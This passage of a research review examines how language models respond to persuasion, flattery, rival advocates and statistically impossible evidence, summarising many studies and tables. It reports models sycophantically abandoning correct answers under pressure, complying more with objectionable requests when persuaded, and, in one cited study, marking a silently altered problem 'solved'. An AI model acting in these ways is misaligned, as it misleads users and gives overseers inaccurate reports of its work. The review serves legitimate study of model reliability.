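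Neither fruit is correct, so these votes need not involve any change of belief. On factual questions, Shapira and colleagues found that whether the user would see the answer made little difference. A model may also conform because it recognises the experiment. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120B conformed on Asch-style tasks only when the prompt named the experiment, and it sometimes stated the correct answer before overriding it. Two Llama models behaved the same whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

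### Flattery and favours

Friendly wording can make a model much more likely to agree with a user. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with the user on 93% of a set of contested topics when the prompt presented the conversation as a chat between friends, compared with 5% for neutral wording and 2% for expert wording. In those last two cases, the model mostly declined to endorse either side, so the friendly wording may have made it more willing to voice agreement without changing any belief.

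In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) included flattery among eleven strategies for promoting false claims, such as that a writer had worked in Paris rather than Munich. No strategy worked best across all models and subjects. A language model wrote the messages and could invent supporting details, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of flattery.

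The largest study of favours, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), measured compliance with requests, not change in belief. Across 126,000 conversations with matched controls, principles of persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% overall. Reciprocity raised it from 24% to 31%, liking from 19% to 26%, and unity, meaning a sense of shared identity, from 23% to 45%. Meincke and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the principles, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each one.

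No published study appears to test reciprocity on harmless factual claims. Ju and colleagues' eleven strategies do not include it. *Can LLMs be Scammed?* (2024) tests it, but on decisions such as whether to invest in a fraudulent company. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) found examples of Cialdini's other six principles in a collection of misleading claims but none of reciprocity, probably because a favour needs an exchange and the collection consisted of single statements. This may also explain the gap in research on models, since most factual tests use a single prompt. A suitable test would need a conversation in which the user helps the model and then makes a false claim, and a control in which the user gives the same information without presenting it as a favour. The control is needed because the model might trust the user more if the help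 was accurate, which would be a sensible response to evidence.

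## How far does the quality of an argument move models?

Petty and colleagues measured the effect of argument quality by comparing two messages that differed in quality but matched in length and number of arguments. Researchers have rarely done this with language models. Instead, they have compared an argument with no argument, a whole argument with half of one, or a good advocate with a poor one. Most of these comparisons do not separate the effect of quality from the effects of length, fluency (how smoothly a text reads) or topical overlap (how closely its wording matches the question).

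### What reasons add to a bare answer

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions on logic, medicine, common sense and academic subjects, and explain their answers. When two models disagreed, they presented one model's response to the other as a user's challenge. They included roughly equal numbers of cases where the challenge was right and the original answer wrong, and cases where the reverse was true.

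In three versions of the challenge, the model was asked to assess some reasoning and was given the rival's complete reasoning, the same reasoning with half its sentences removed, or just the rival's answer. Three other versions were casual remarks like those a user might type. In a separate condition, the model saw both responses side by side and chose between them. The table shows averages over the eight models, and the values in its last two columns come from applying the signal-detection formulas to those averages.

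| Form of the challenge | Right challenges accepted | Wrong challenges accepted | Discrimination *d′* | Threshold *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 0.54 | −0.15 |
| Half the reasoning | 51.9% | 34.3% | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Answer only | 31.7% | 16.4% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 64.5% | 42.5% | 0.56 | −0.09 |
| Remark on where the reasoning went wrong | 58.8% | 38.1% | 0.53 | 0.04 |
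| "The answer should be C." | 92.9% | 75.7% | 0.77 | −1.08 |
| Both responses side by side | 55.7% | 31.1% | 0.64 | 0.18 |

When challenges included complete reasoning instead of only an answer, models accepted right challenges twice as often and wrong ones nearly three times as often. All eight models accepted more challenges as the amount of reasoning grew. But their discrimination between right and wrong challenges hardly changed, rising from 0.50 to 0.54 (or from 0.54 to 0.64 when calculated per model and then averaged). The reasoning mainly made models more willing to accept challenges, whether right or wrong.

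Kim and Khashabi conclude that models are more likely to accept feedback that includes reasoning, even when the reasoning is flawed. Either route could produce this result. When a capable model gets a question wrong, it usually has a plausible case for its answer, and a recipient on the central route can be misled by weighing that case. A recipient on the peripheral route could instead treat the presence of several steps as a sign of competence, much as Chaiken's students may have been swayed by the number of arguments. Removing half the sentences doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it makes the challenge shorter, less complete and less coherent at once.

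The casual remarks show how strongly a cue can influence models without any reasons. The models accepted 84.5% of all challenges that said "The answer should be C", but only 24.1% of those that gave the same letter in a request to assess some reasoning. This 60-point gap is almost twice the gain from adding complete reasoning (32 points). Some of the gap may be sensible, since someone who says "should be" could have seen the answer key.

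Measured by *d′*, which allows for how readily a model accepts challenges overall, the models distinguished right challenges from wrong ones better after a casual assertion than after any other kind of challenge. Kim and Khashabi suggest that casual assertiveness works indiscriminately, because the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong challenges was only 17 percentage points, compared with 21 for complete reasoning. But that gap has to shrink when a model accepts nearly everything. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception and fits their description well, accepting 97.8% of right assertions and 97.5% of wrong ones.

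To measure quality directly, Kim and Khashabi had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the reasoning on both sides of 319 disputes. Scores were out of 25 and covered clarity, plausible premises, logic, evidence and depth. On average, the challenge scored 0.9 points higher than the original answer when the challenged model changed its answer, and 2.6 points lower when it didn't. The two groups differed by about half a standard deviation, which is a moderate effect and the study's best sign that quality matters.

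However, Kim and Khashabi measured argument quality but did not vary it. A model that is unsure of its answer may argue for it poorly and then abandon it under almost any challenge, which would produce the same correlation. The scores also reward depth and factual accuracy, so they probably depend partly on length and on which side was right.

### The same dispute, side by side

Seven of the eight models accepted the rival answer more often when a user raised it as a challenge than when they compared the two answers side by side. GPT-4o-mini did the opposite. The difference was largest in the Llama models. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 80.3% of wrong answers in conversation and 43.4% side by side. On average, the side-by-side format reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 14 points and of right answers by 11, so it too changed the models' threshold for accepting an answer more than their ability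 to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Kim and Khashabi attribute this to conversational framing, and they advise users who want to correct a model to present the dispute as an evaluation in a new session. But their side-by-side prompt also told the model to analyse both lines of reasoning before it answered, while the conversational prompt asked for just a letter. Lee found that more room to write raised the correction rate much more than the cave rate, so some of the side-by-side advantage may come from the extra analysis. All eight models also date from April 2025 or earlier.

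### Rival advocates in hard legal cases

A judge is supposed to be open to good arguments without simply siding with the better advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how models handle this, using 15 appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Then 20 set-ups of these and other models, allowed different amounts of reasoning, decided the cases after reading one argument from each side.

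Each advocate appeared equally often on either side, so a judge that ignored the arguments would have picked each advocate about half the time. None of the 20 judges did. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won 58–70% of the time on average, and 63–90% of the time when Suttle and Lillis paired the two most unequal advocates.

These figures show that the advocate matters, but "stronger" here only means more successful with the judge models. Suttle and Lillis therefore asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments for the same side. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, and it was also the most successful with the models. Neither rated GPT-4o the worst, although it was consistently the least persuasive to the models, so the models were apparently responding to something the graduates did not value. The graduates' ratings are not a very reliable standard, though,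 because the two agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs.

The advocates differed in style and fluency as well as in legal content. To isolate the effect of content, Suttle and Lillis had two copies of the same model argue against each other and gave one a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight pairings of two advocates with four judges, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Only one result was statistically reliable by itself, but a better record in all eight is unlikely to be chance (p = .004). This is among the better evidence that content moves models, because the same model wrote both arguments. However, the effect is small, and the summary may have made the arguments longer or more specific as well as better.

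The number of arguments also seemed to influence some judges. When one side made more arguments than the other, it won 59% of the time with the small model Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, but only 43% of the time with Gemini 3 Pro on a small reasoning budget. The argument counts are rough because a model produced them, and two human annotators who tried the same task agreed on only one text in 50. Still, Chaiken's theory would predict that a recipient relying on heuristics would favor the side with more arguments, as Qwen3-8B did.

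A judge that looks hard to persuade may be unable to tell the arguments apart. The stronger advocate had a smaller advantage with GPT-5-nano, on its lowest reasoning setting, than with almost any other judge. But swapping the order of the parties reversed 58% of GPT-5-nano's decisions, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5-nano also changed its decision 82% of the time when it read an argument for the opposite side with no reply. GPT-5.1, which the advocates also moved little, did so in only 17–19% of such cases. GPT-5.1 probably resisted the advocates in the two-sided trials because it had its own view, whereas GPT-5-nano was closer to guessing.

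These one-sided trials are a second test of whether conversation makes models easier to persuade. Suttle and Lillis presented the opposing argument either in a new prompt or as a reply to the model's own earlier decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger of its two reasoning budgets, changed its decision 11% of the time in the new prompt and 55% of the time in the conversation. GPT-5.1 on low reasoning changed its decision less often in the conversation, 6% of the time compared with 19% in the new prompt. Conversation therefore makes some models much easier to persuade, but Kim and Khashabi's result does not generalise to all models.

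### Relevance, novelty and style

In 2024, relevance was the best available explanation of what convinces models. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, one paragraph for each answer and recorded how often a model's answer matched a given paragraph's. Then they edited the paragraphs and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!"

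Adding scientific references, more information or a neutral tone to a paragraph either made no difference to its win rate or reduced it. Adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. That sentence gives no reason for either answer, so the gain came from topical overlap alone. The style edits are harder to interpret, because a reference that a model adds may only look like evidence, and ignoring it could be good judgement. Wan and colleagues also found that the models' ratings of how convincing a paragraph was had little to do with how often it won, so these ratings are a poor substitute for measuring how an argument changes a model's answers.

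Later work suggests that models still respond to topical overlap but now respond to other features too. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, assembled 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight models read each reply separately, played the part of the poster and judged whether the reply had changed "their" view.

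The models agreed with the real posters only slightly more often than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ran from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half the replies had succeeded, so a kappa of 0.178 means GPT-5.5 was right about 59% of the time. Chen, Chen and Li did not ask other people to make the same predictions, so there is no human score to compare this with. A stranger might do little better, because the poster's reaction also depends on the poster's mood, background and patience. The models agreed with one another much more than with the posters, which suggests that they share a standard that differs from the posters'.

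The next table shows how features of a reply were related to its persuasiveness. A figure above 1 means the feature was associated with more persuasion, and a figure below 1 means it was associated with less.

| Feature of the reply | Real posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other pages | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Words that were not in the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Assertive wording | 1.07 | 1.01 (not reliable) |
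| Bullet points and similar formatting | 1.06 (not reliable) | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (not reliable) | 0.90 |

Longer replies and replies with links were more successful with both people and models. The clearest difference was that replies with new material did better with people, while replies that stayed close to the post's vocabulary did better with models. The result for models fits what Wan and colleagues found with much older models. The evidence for a difference over formatting is weak. Chen, Chen and Li list formatting among the things that sway models more than people, but the two estimates are nearly the same, and the one for people only just missed statistical significance.

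The models also gave less weight to emotion and more to credibility than the posters did. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of posters and 24% of models, though there were only about 60 such replies. Replies that combined a claim of experience or expertise with other appeals persuaded the models more often than they persuaded the posters.

None of this is a controlled test of quality, because nobody varied the replies. The successful ones may have been longer, better argued and more relevant all at once. The models were also judging whether somebody else's view would change, not changing their own. Their verdicts depended heavily on the role they were given. When Chen, Chen and Li asked them to act as outside observers and predict the poster's reaction to the same replies, all eight reported persuasion less often than when they answered as the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite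 wrongly accepted a reply in 37.6% of its judgements as the poster and in 8.6% as an observer.

### Does confidence follow the evidence?

A model's confidence ought to rise with the strength of the evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested whether it does in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. On science questions, good evidence raised GPT-4o's average stated confidence from 92.5% to 98.6% and its accuracy from 73% to 91.5%. But bad evidence did not always lower confidence. When GPT-3.5 Turbo read faulty explanations of school maths problems, its confidence rose from 74% to 93%, even though its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

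The models also accepted answers that came with poor reasons. Explanations that reached the correct answer by guesswork or vague memory raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions to 88%, nearly as high as the good evidence did, while its stated confidence fell to 90.2%. A guess can be a useful hint, so some change in its answers is reasonable. But the weakness of the reasons seems to have affected only the model's stated confidence, not its choice of answer.

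Kim, Kim and Thorne then compared stronger and weaker versions of evidence for the same correct answer. The stronger version came from a more reputable source, gave more detail, reported newer findings or described a controlled experiment instead of a casual observation. The models stated higher confidence when given the stronger versions (p = .015), but the probabilities they assigned to the words of their answers did not reliably rise. Accuracy was sometimes lower when the evidence came from a more reputable source or gave more detail.

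Of these four comparisons, only the one between an experiment and an observation is mainly about argument quality. A source's reputation is a peripheral cue, recency is largely one too, and extra detail adds length. In the comparison between an experiment and an observation, the stronger evidence raised both stated confidence and accuracy. This modestly supports central updating, but the result comes from two models that are now old.

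People who watched models update were more approving. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), 45 annotators thought the models' beliefs had moved in the right direction in 77% of cases after one turn of conversation and 83% after two. But this is an easy test, because a model could often pass it by moving a little towards every argument.

### Fallacies and sound arguments

A good way to measure the effect of argument quality would be to compare a fallacious argument with a sound one for the same conclusion, matched in length and tone. No recent study appears to have done this. The closest is *Truth or Sophistry?*, a benchmark in which Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared fallacious arguments with a bare claim. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly and on which it did not accept a false claim stated without support. They then presented up to three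 arguments for that claim, all built on one of ten fallacies.

On one set of trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B withstood all three arguments 45% of the time, GPT-4 71% and DeepSeek-V3 90%. Resistance also varied widely by type of fallacy. The largest Llama 3.1 model resisted hasty generalisations in 72% of cases but equivocation, which switches between two meanings of a word, in only 19%. GPT-4 was weakest against appeals to authority, which it resisted 39% of the time. An appeal to authority is a cue presented as an argument, so this result is evidence about the influence of named experts as much as about reasoning.

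After reading fallacious arguments, these models gave up answers that they had kept when they saw only the bare claim, but the fallacies may not be the reason. The models saw the bare claim once and the arguments up to three times, so repetition could account for some of the change. The arguments were also longer than the claim and contained invented facts. A model that accepts a valid inference from an invented fact has been misinformed, but it hasn't missed a fallacy.

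Shen and colleagues chose questions with a single right answer because earlier debates on topics such as the length of the school day could not show whether a model had made a mistake. But a test that uses only arguments for wrong answers can't include a sound argument. A sound argument, in the logician's sense, has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, so its conclusion must be true. Comparing sound arguments with fallacious ones would require true conclusions, with some models given a sound argument and others a fallacious one.

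Researchers can also vary quality by using debatable questions, where people can rate several arguments for the same position. *Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025) drew on a collection of about 30,000 arguments on 71 topics that crowdworkers had written and rated. Kaur reports that an argument's strength affected how often four models moved in its direction, but gives too few figures to judge the size of the effect. The ratings may also reflect length and fluency. Ju and colleagues treated argument quality, argument quantity and fluency as separate strategies, but they varied each one by instructing a model to use it, and a model told to argue well may also write more, and more fluently. Fluency was among the most effective strategies when GPT-4o was both the persuader and the listener, so an experiment that doesn't control for it could easily attribute its effect to argument quality.

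## Can models tell sound evidence from evidence that only looks rigorous?

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, June 2026) is probably the cleanest test so far of whether models respond to the substance of evidence or to its appearance. It uses pairs of messages that match in wording, length and tone, but only one message in each pair reports statistics that its study could have produced. Pradhan and Goley created these pairs by changing little more than a few digits.

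### Four sources in a chat

Each model acted as an assistant in a workplace chat where four sources gave conflicting estimates. In one scenario, an investment firm wants to know another company's customer retention rate. In one version of this scenario, a senior partner guesses 85%, a bank's report gives 82%, and an executive at one of the company's customers reports 80%, but the investment firm's own analyst estimates 49%. The partner then asks the assistant for its best estimate.

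The analyst's message came in six forms:

| Form | What the analyst offers in support of 49% |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | "My churn model", with no details |
| Sound method | 18 months of sales records on 2,400 accounts, with a standard statistical correction |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same, plus a 95% confidence interval of 46–52% |
| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same, but with an interval of 48.97–49.03% and a tiny p-value |
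| Misapplied jargon | A real statistical procedure that does not suit the question |
| Misapplied jargon with statistics | The same, plus a measure of how well the model fits |

A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has estimated a figure. With 2,400 accounts and a retention rate near 49%, the interval should be about 4 percentage points wide. An interval 0.06 points wide would require more than ten million accounts.

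The other two scenarios had subtler flaws. In the second, a marketing team was measuring how much revenue an advertising campaign earned per dollar spent, and its analyst reported a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment in 14 regions. There are only 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two equal groups, so a test that compares the real split with all the others can't give a p-value below about 0.0003. In the third, a health department was estimating how many people had a disease, and its analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between data sources so noisy that the correlation should be about 0.75 at most.

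Pradhan and Goley's factorial design paired each of the six forms with zero to three other sources on the analyst's side. They also varied whether sources disclosed conflicts of interest and whether the chat drew attention to the partner's seniority. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5; GPT-5.4; and two open models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think.

To measure how far a model followed the analyst, they defined the Source Preference Index (SPI):

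SPI = (model's estimate − consensus) ÷ (source's figure − consensus)

The consensus is the average of the other sources, about 82% in the example. If the model answers 55%, its SPI is (55 − 82) ÷ (49 − 82) = 0.82, so it has moved 82% of the way from the consensus to the analyst's figure. That move may be reasonable, because the chat doesn't include the true rate and an analysis of 2,400 accounts may well be better evidence than a partner's guess. But if the model can tell sound evidence from evidence that only looks rigorous, its SPI should fall when the analyst's statistics are impossible.

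### How much credit the impossible statistics earned

When the analyst stood alone, a sound method with valid statistics raised the SPI by an average of 0.445 compared with a bare claim. Disclosing conflicts of interest changed it by only 0.018, and the partner's seniority made no difference. Models therefore responded much more to the content of the analyst's message than to the social cues around it.

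Part of that rise came from the valid statistics rather than the description of the method. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much to the estimates as valid ones did, although they should have added nothing. Misapplied jargon moved the estimates barely more than a bare claim did, so technical language alone was not enough. OLMo was a partial exception. When Pradhan and Goley asked the models to name the most credible source instead of giving an estimate, OLMo chose the analyst with the misapplied jargon and statistics 78% of the time, compared with 9% for the bare claim.

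The models could often find the flaws. Pradhan and Goley showed them only the analyst's message, told them they were statistical reviewers, and counted how often they named the specific flaw. The researchers then had another model check whether the reasoning traces in the four-source chats questioned the same statistics. The table averages the published figures over the models. "Influence" is the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, so 25% would be an equal share.

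| Scenario | Named the flaw in isolation | Questioned it in the chat | Influence, method only | Influence, valid statistics | Influence, impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 99% | 19% | 42% | 60% | 47% |
| Advertising | 8% | 2% | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Disease prevalence | 78% | 3% | 65% | 74% | 79% |

The overall figure is 74%, but the scenarios differ widely. On customer retention, where the flaw is plainest, impossible statistics added only about 30% as much influence as valid ones. In that scenario, the analyst had about as much influence on Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 with impossible statistics as with none, which meets Pradhan and Goley's standard for a rational reader.

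The advertising scenario provides little evidence about whether the models have ability they don't use, because they rarely found its flaw even in isolation. It also may not be a flaw. The analyst doesn't say which test produced the p-value, and the confidence interval beside it, from 3.1 to 5.3 dollars earned per dollar spent, would imply a very small p-value in an ordinary test of whether the campaign broke even.

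The disease scenario is the best evidence that models fail to use an ability they have. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the flaw in 96% of its reviews but questioned the correlation in fewer than 2% of the chats. The analyst's influence on the model rose from 75% with the valid correlation of 0.71 to 84% with the impossible correlation of 0.97, presumably because the higher number looks more impressive.

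Models that questioned the statistics usually endorsed the analyst anyway. On customer retention, they did so in 48% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the interval "seems unrealistically precise", but still gave the analyst significant weight and estimated 52% to 55%. On the Bayesian account, an impossible figure should make the whole report less credible, including the description of the method, because it is evidence of carelessness or fabrication. Relying on the analyst can still be defended, because an analyst who misreports an interval may have the right average.

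The comparison between isolation and chat has a weakness, because it changes the task as well as the number of sources. In isolation, the models looked for errors and criticised every message, including the valid ones, whereas in the chat they produced an estimate. A result from the retention scenario suggests that the task matters a lot. When asked which of the four sources was most credible, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the analyst 94% of the time if the analyst's message described only the method, but 52% of the time if it also included impossible statistics. So the model could mark the analyst down for those statistics with all four sources present, at least when asked about credibility.

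### Looking for the flaw in the activations

Pradhan and Goley also looked in the activations of Qwen and OLMo for signs of the flaws. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish two kinds of message using a model's activations. They tested each probe on a different scenario from the one it was trained on, so that it could not succeed by memorising the details of a single chat. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random message of one kind above a random message of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

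In the four-source chats, the probe for distinguishing sound methods from misapplied jargon scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. It still scored about 0.9 in both models after Pradhan and Goley removed the effect of technical-term density in the messages, so that density alone does not explain the results. *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (2026) likewise found internal features that link descriptions of rigorous methods with high research quality.

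The probe for telling valid statistics from impossible ones scored 0.52 and 0.56 in the chats, barely better than guessing. For messages shown in isolation, Pradhan and Goley report averages of 0.87 and 0.88. They conclude that the models represent numerical validity in isolation and suppress it when they have to combine several sources.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A probe that ranks everything backwards gets a perfect isolation score. For example, a probe trained on the disease scenario ranked every retention message the wrong way round, and its raw score of 0 was adjusted to 1. Without this adjustment, the isolation averages are about 0.40 and 0.46, so the models had no general signal for invalid numbers even in isolation.

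The probes did transfer between the retention and advertising scenarios, with scores of 0.78 to 1. But Qwen and OLMo almost never named the advertising flaw, so the probes were probably detecting something simpler, such as the long string of zeros in both flawed p-values. The signal also persisted in at least one chat, where a probe trained and tested on the retention scenario alone still scored 0.995 in OLMo. The finding about method is more reliable, though Pradhan and Goley replaced the whole description to create the misapplied jargon and changed only a few characters to create the impossible statistics, which made the jargon change much easier to detect.

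### Telling models to check

Pradhan and Goley then tried three additions to the prompt. A general instruction to evaluate all sources critically made little difference. An instruction to verify that each source's statistics were consistent lowered the SPI in all six models, by 0.04 to 0.24 for impossible statistics but also by 0.03 to 0.17 for valid ones. The last addition was a list of the relevant checks, such as whether an interval's width fits the sample size. Writing such a list requires knowing the flaws in advance, so it served to show the most that prompting could achieve.

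Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting makes models sceptical of all evidence instead of better at judging it, but their own figures for the checklist are more encouraging. The table gives the SPI when the analyst stood alone.

| Model | Valid, no checklist | Impossible, no checklist | Valid, checklist | Impossible, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
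| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The checklist widened the gap between responses to valid and impossible statistics in all six models, from an average of 0.04 to 0.18. It also made the two larger Claude models trust valid statistics less, and Qwen and OLMo trust impossible ones more. In signal detection terms, it shifted the models' thresholds in different directions but improved discrimination in all six. A prompt could therefore help the models tell the two apart, although this one gave them the answer.

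### An argument that works as a cue

The models were able to check the numbers against the method but mostly failed to, which is what Petty and Cacioppo would expect of someone with little motivation to think. But the models were not ignoring the message, since they distinguished a suitable method from an unsuitable one, and that takes some understanding of the analysis.

The two-route account usually places the cue outside the argument, in the speaker or the setting. Petty and Cacioppo allow a long list of reasons to serve as a cue, but in that case the reader just notices the list's length. Here the cue was a statistic that would have been a good reason if it were valid. An experiment that varied only the source's credentials would not have detected the statistic's effect. In an experiment that compared a detailed analysis with a bare claim, the effect would have looked like central updating.

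More reasoning did not help much either. The four models that can run with or without a reasoning trace gave valid and impossible statistics similar weight in both modes. Lee's models did better when they had more room to write, but the user had told them that something was wrong. The models in the chat got no such warning, and they used their reasoning to weigh the sources instead of checking them.

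Pradhan and Goley ran more than a million trials, but these reused only three scenarios, each with one kind of numerical flaw, and two of the three flaws need specialist knowledge to spot. They didn't test people, so the experiment can't show whether models are worse than people at spotting such flaws. People have similar weaknesses. Pradhan and Goley cite a 2012 study by Eriksson in which readers without mathematical training judged research to be better when it included a meaningless equation.

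### Other evidence of flaws noticed and ignored

Nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply yet, but other experiments have found that models can notice an error without acting on it. In *CausalT5k* (2026), five models named the flaw in a causal argument in 77–91% of cases, but in roughly half of all cases they named it and then gave an answer that did not account for it. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared false claims shown alone with the same claims inside routine tasks. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of them alone and 10% inside a task. That drop probably overstates the problem, because the tasks included an instruction that discouraged unrequested commentary, so a model may have recognised the error but not mentioned it because the user seemed to want that.

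*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) points to a different problem: models misjudge how reliable sources are. How far the models moved towards a claim barely correlated with its source's actual reliability (0.09), but correlated moderately with their own ratings of that reliability (0.46). Many of their errors therefore came from inaccurate ratings rather than from failing to use accurate ones. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false, but no better at weighing sources by reliability.

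Newer models seem more likely to act on a flaw when they have a single problem to solve. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave models 30 mechanics problems without warning them that each contained an impossible value or assumption. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment, rejected 2 of the 30, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected all 30. Three other recent models failed to reject 12 between them. In 11 of those cases, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected version and marked the original problem "solved". Software that checked only the status would therefore not detect the flaw, even though a person reading the whole reply would see it.

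Recent models also respond to the content of real statistics, but too strongly. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol up to sixteen published biology results, one at a time, and asked after each how probable a related hypothesis was. On average, the probabilities rose after supporting results, fell after contrary ones and moved little after inconclusive ones. But the shifts were larger than the evidence justified, and the models' forecasts were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time. All the results were genuine, so the study did not test whether these models would give less weight to an impossible one.

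## What makes a model more responsive to reasons?

Both theories predict that more elaboration makes argument quality matter more and cues matter less. Researchers can give a language model more room to reason, or train it to handle challenges better. Most tests of these methods offer the model only wrong answers and count how often it accepts them. That count can fall because the model has become better at telling good challenges from bad ones, or just because it has become harder to persuade, so the most useful tests also include challenges that the model should accept.

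### Room to reason

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* compares direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in six models. For about 3,000 factual questions, the prompt included a wrong answer, presented either as the user's guess or as a Stanford professor's suggestion. The table, from the same paper, shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer for the suggested one.

| Model | User, direct answer | User, with reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, with reasoning |
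|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |

Reasoning reduced deference in five of the six models. In four of them it also narrowed the gap between professor and user, as the theories predict for a cue. In Qwen2.5, the gap fell from 46 points to 12. Claude 3.5 Sonnet deferred more when it reasoned.

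The study also sorts the answers into four types: deferential both with and without reasoning, only without it, only with it, and never. On factual questions with a professor's suggestion, reasoning removed deference in 1,610 cases and introduced it in 347, more than half of them from Claude. On opinion questions with a user's suggestion, it removed deference in 1,705 cases and introduced it in 1,834. Reasoning therefore had a clear benefit on factual questions, but its benefit on opinion questions is doubtful. Because the suggested answer to the factual questions was always wrong, a model that had simply become more stubborn would produce the same figures on them.

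Reasoning may help mainly by letting a model work out the answer for itself. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models logic puzzles with reasoning switched off, then had a user press a wrong answer for three turns. They calculated the fewest clues needed to rule out each wrong answer. The models ended up adopting the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough, and in 48% when 12 or 16 were needed.

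On the harder puzzles, models gave in to the user in 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% when they could not. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all of these puzzles and never adopted the wrong answer. In Petty and Cacioppo's terms, reasoning gave the models the ability to check the user's claim. Reasoning had less consistent effects on personal choices, which have no answer to check. The share of conversations in which Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed the user's choice fell from 44% to 25%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed at about 90%.

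These results don't show that reasoning made the models weigh the user's case, because the user offered no evidence about the puzzle. Following a confident user may also be reasonable when the model can't solve the puzzle itself.

Lee's experiment with reply limits is a better test of discrimination because Lee challenged wrong answers as well as right ones. The table applies the signal-detection formulas to Lee's correction and cave rates.

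| Model and questions | Discrimination *d′*, short limit | Discrimination *d′*, long limit | Threshold *c*, short limit | Threshold *c*, long limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 0.22 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1.00 | 1.79 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-2 7B, general knowledge | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

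With a higher token limit, all the models changed their answers more readily, and the Qwen models also became much better at choosing which answers to change. OLMo-2 improved only slightly at this, though its short limit was 256 tokens instead of 96.

Lee also found a sign of this separation in the models' activations. A probe trained to predict which wrong answers a model would correct could also predict which right answers it would abandon, but only when the limit cut replies short. When models could finish, the probe added nothing to what their initial confidence predicted. A single tendency to change answers therefore seems to govern both outcomes when a reply is interrupted, but not when it is finished. Because the short limit usually stopped replies partway, the comparison is between finished and unfinished reasoning, and it provides less evidence about whether a model that has finished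 would gain from thinking longer.

### Reasoning when someone else argues

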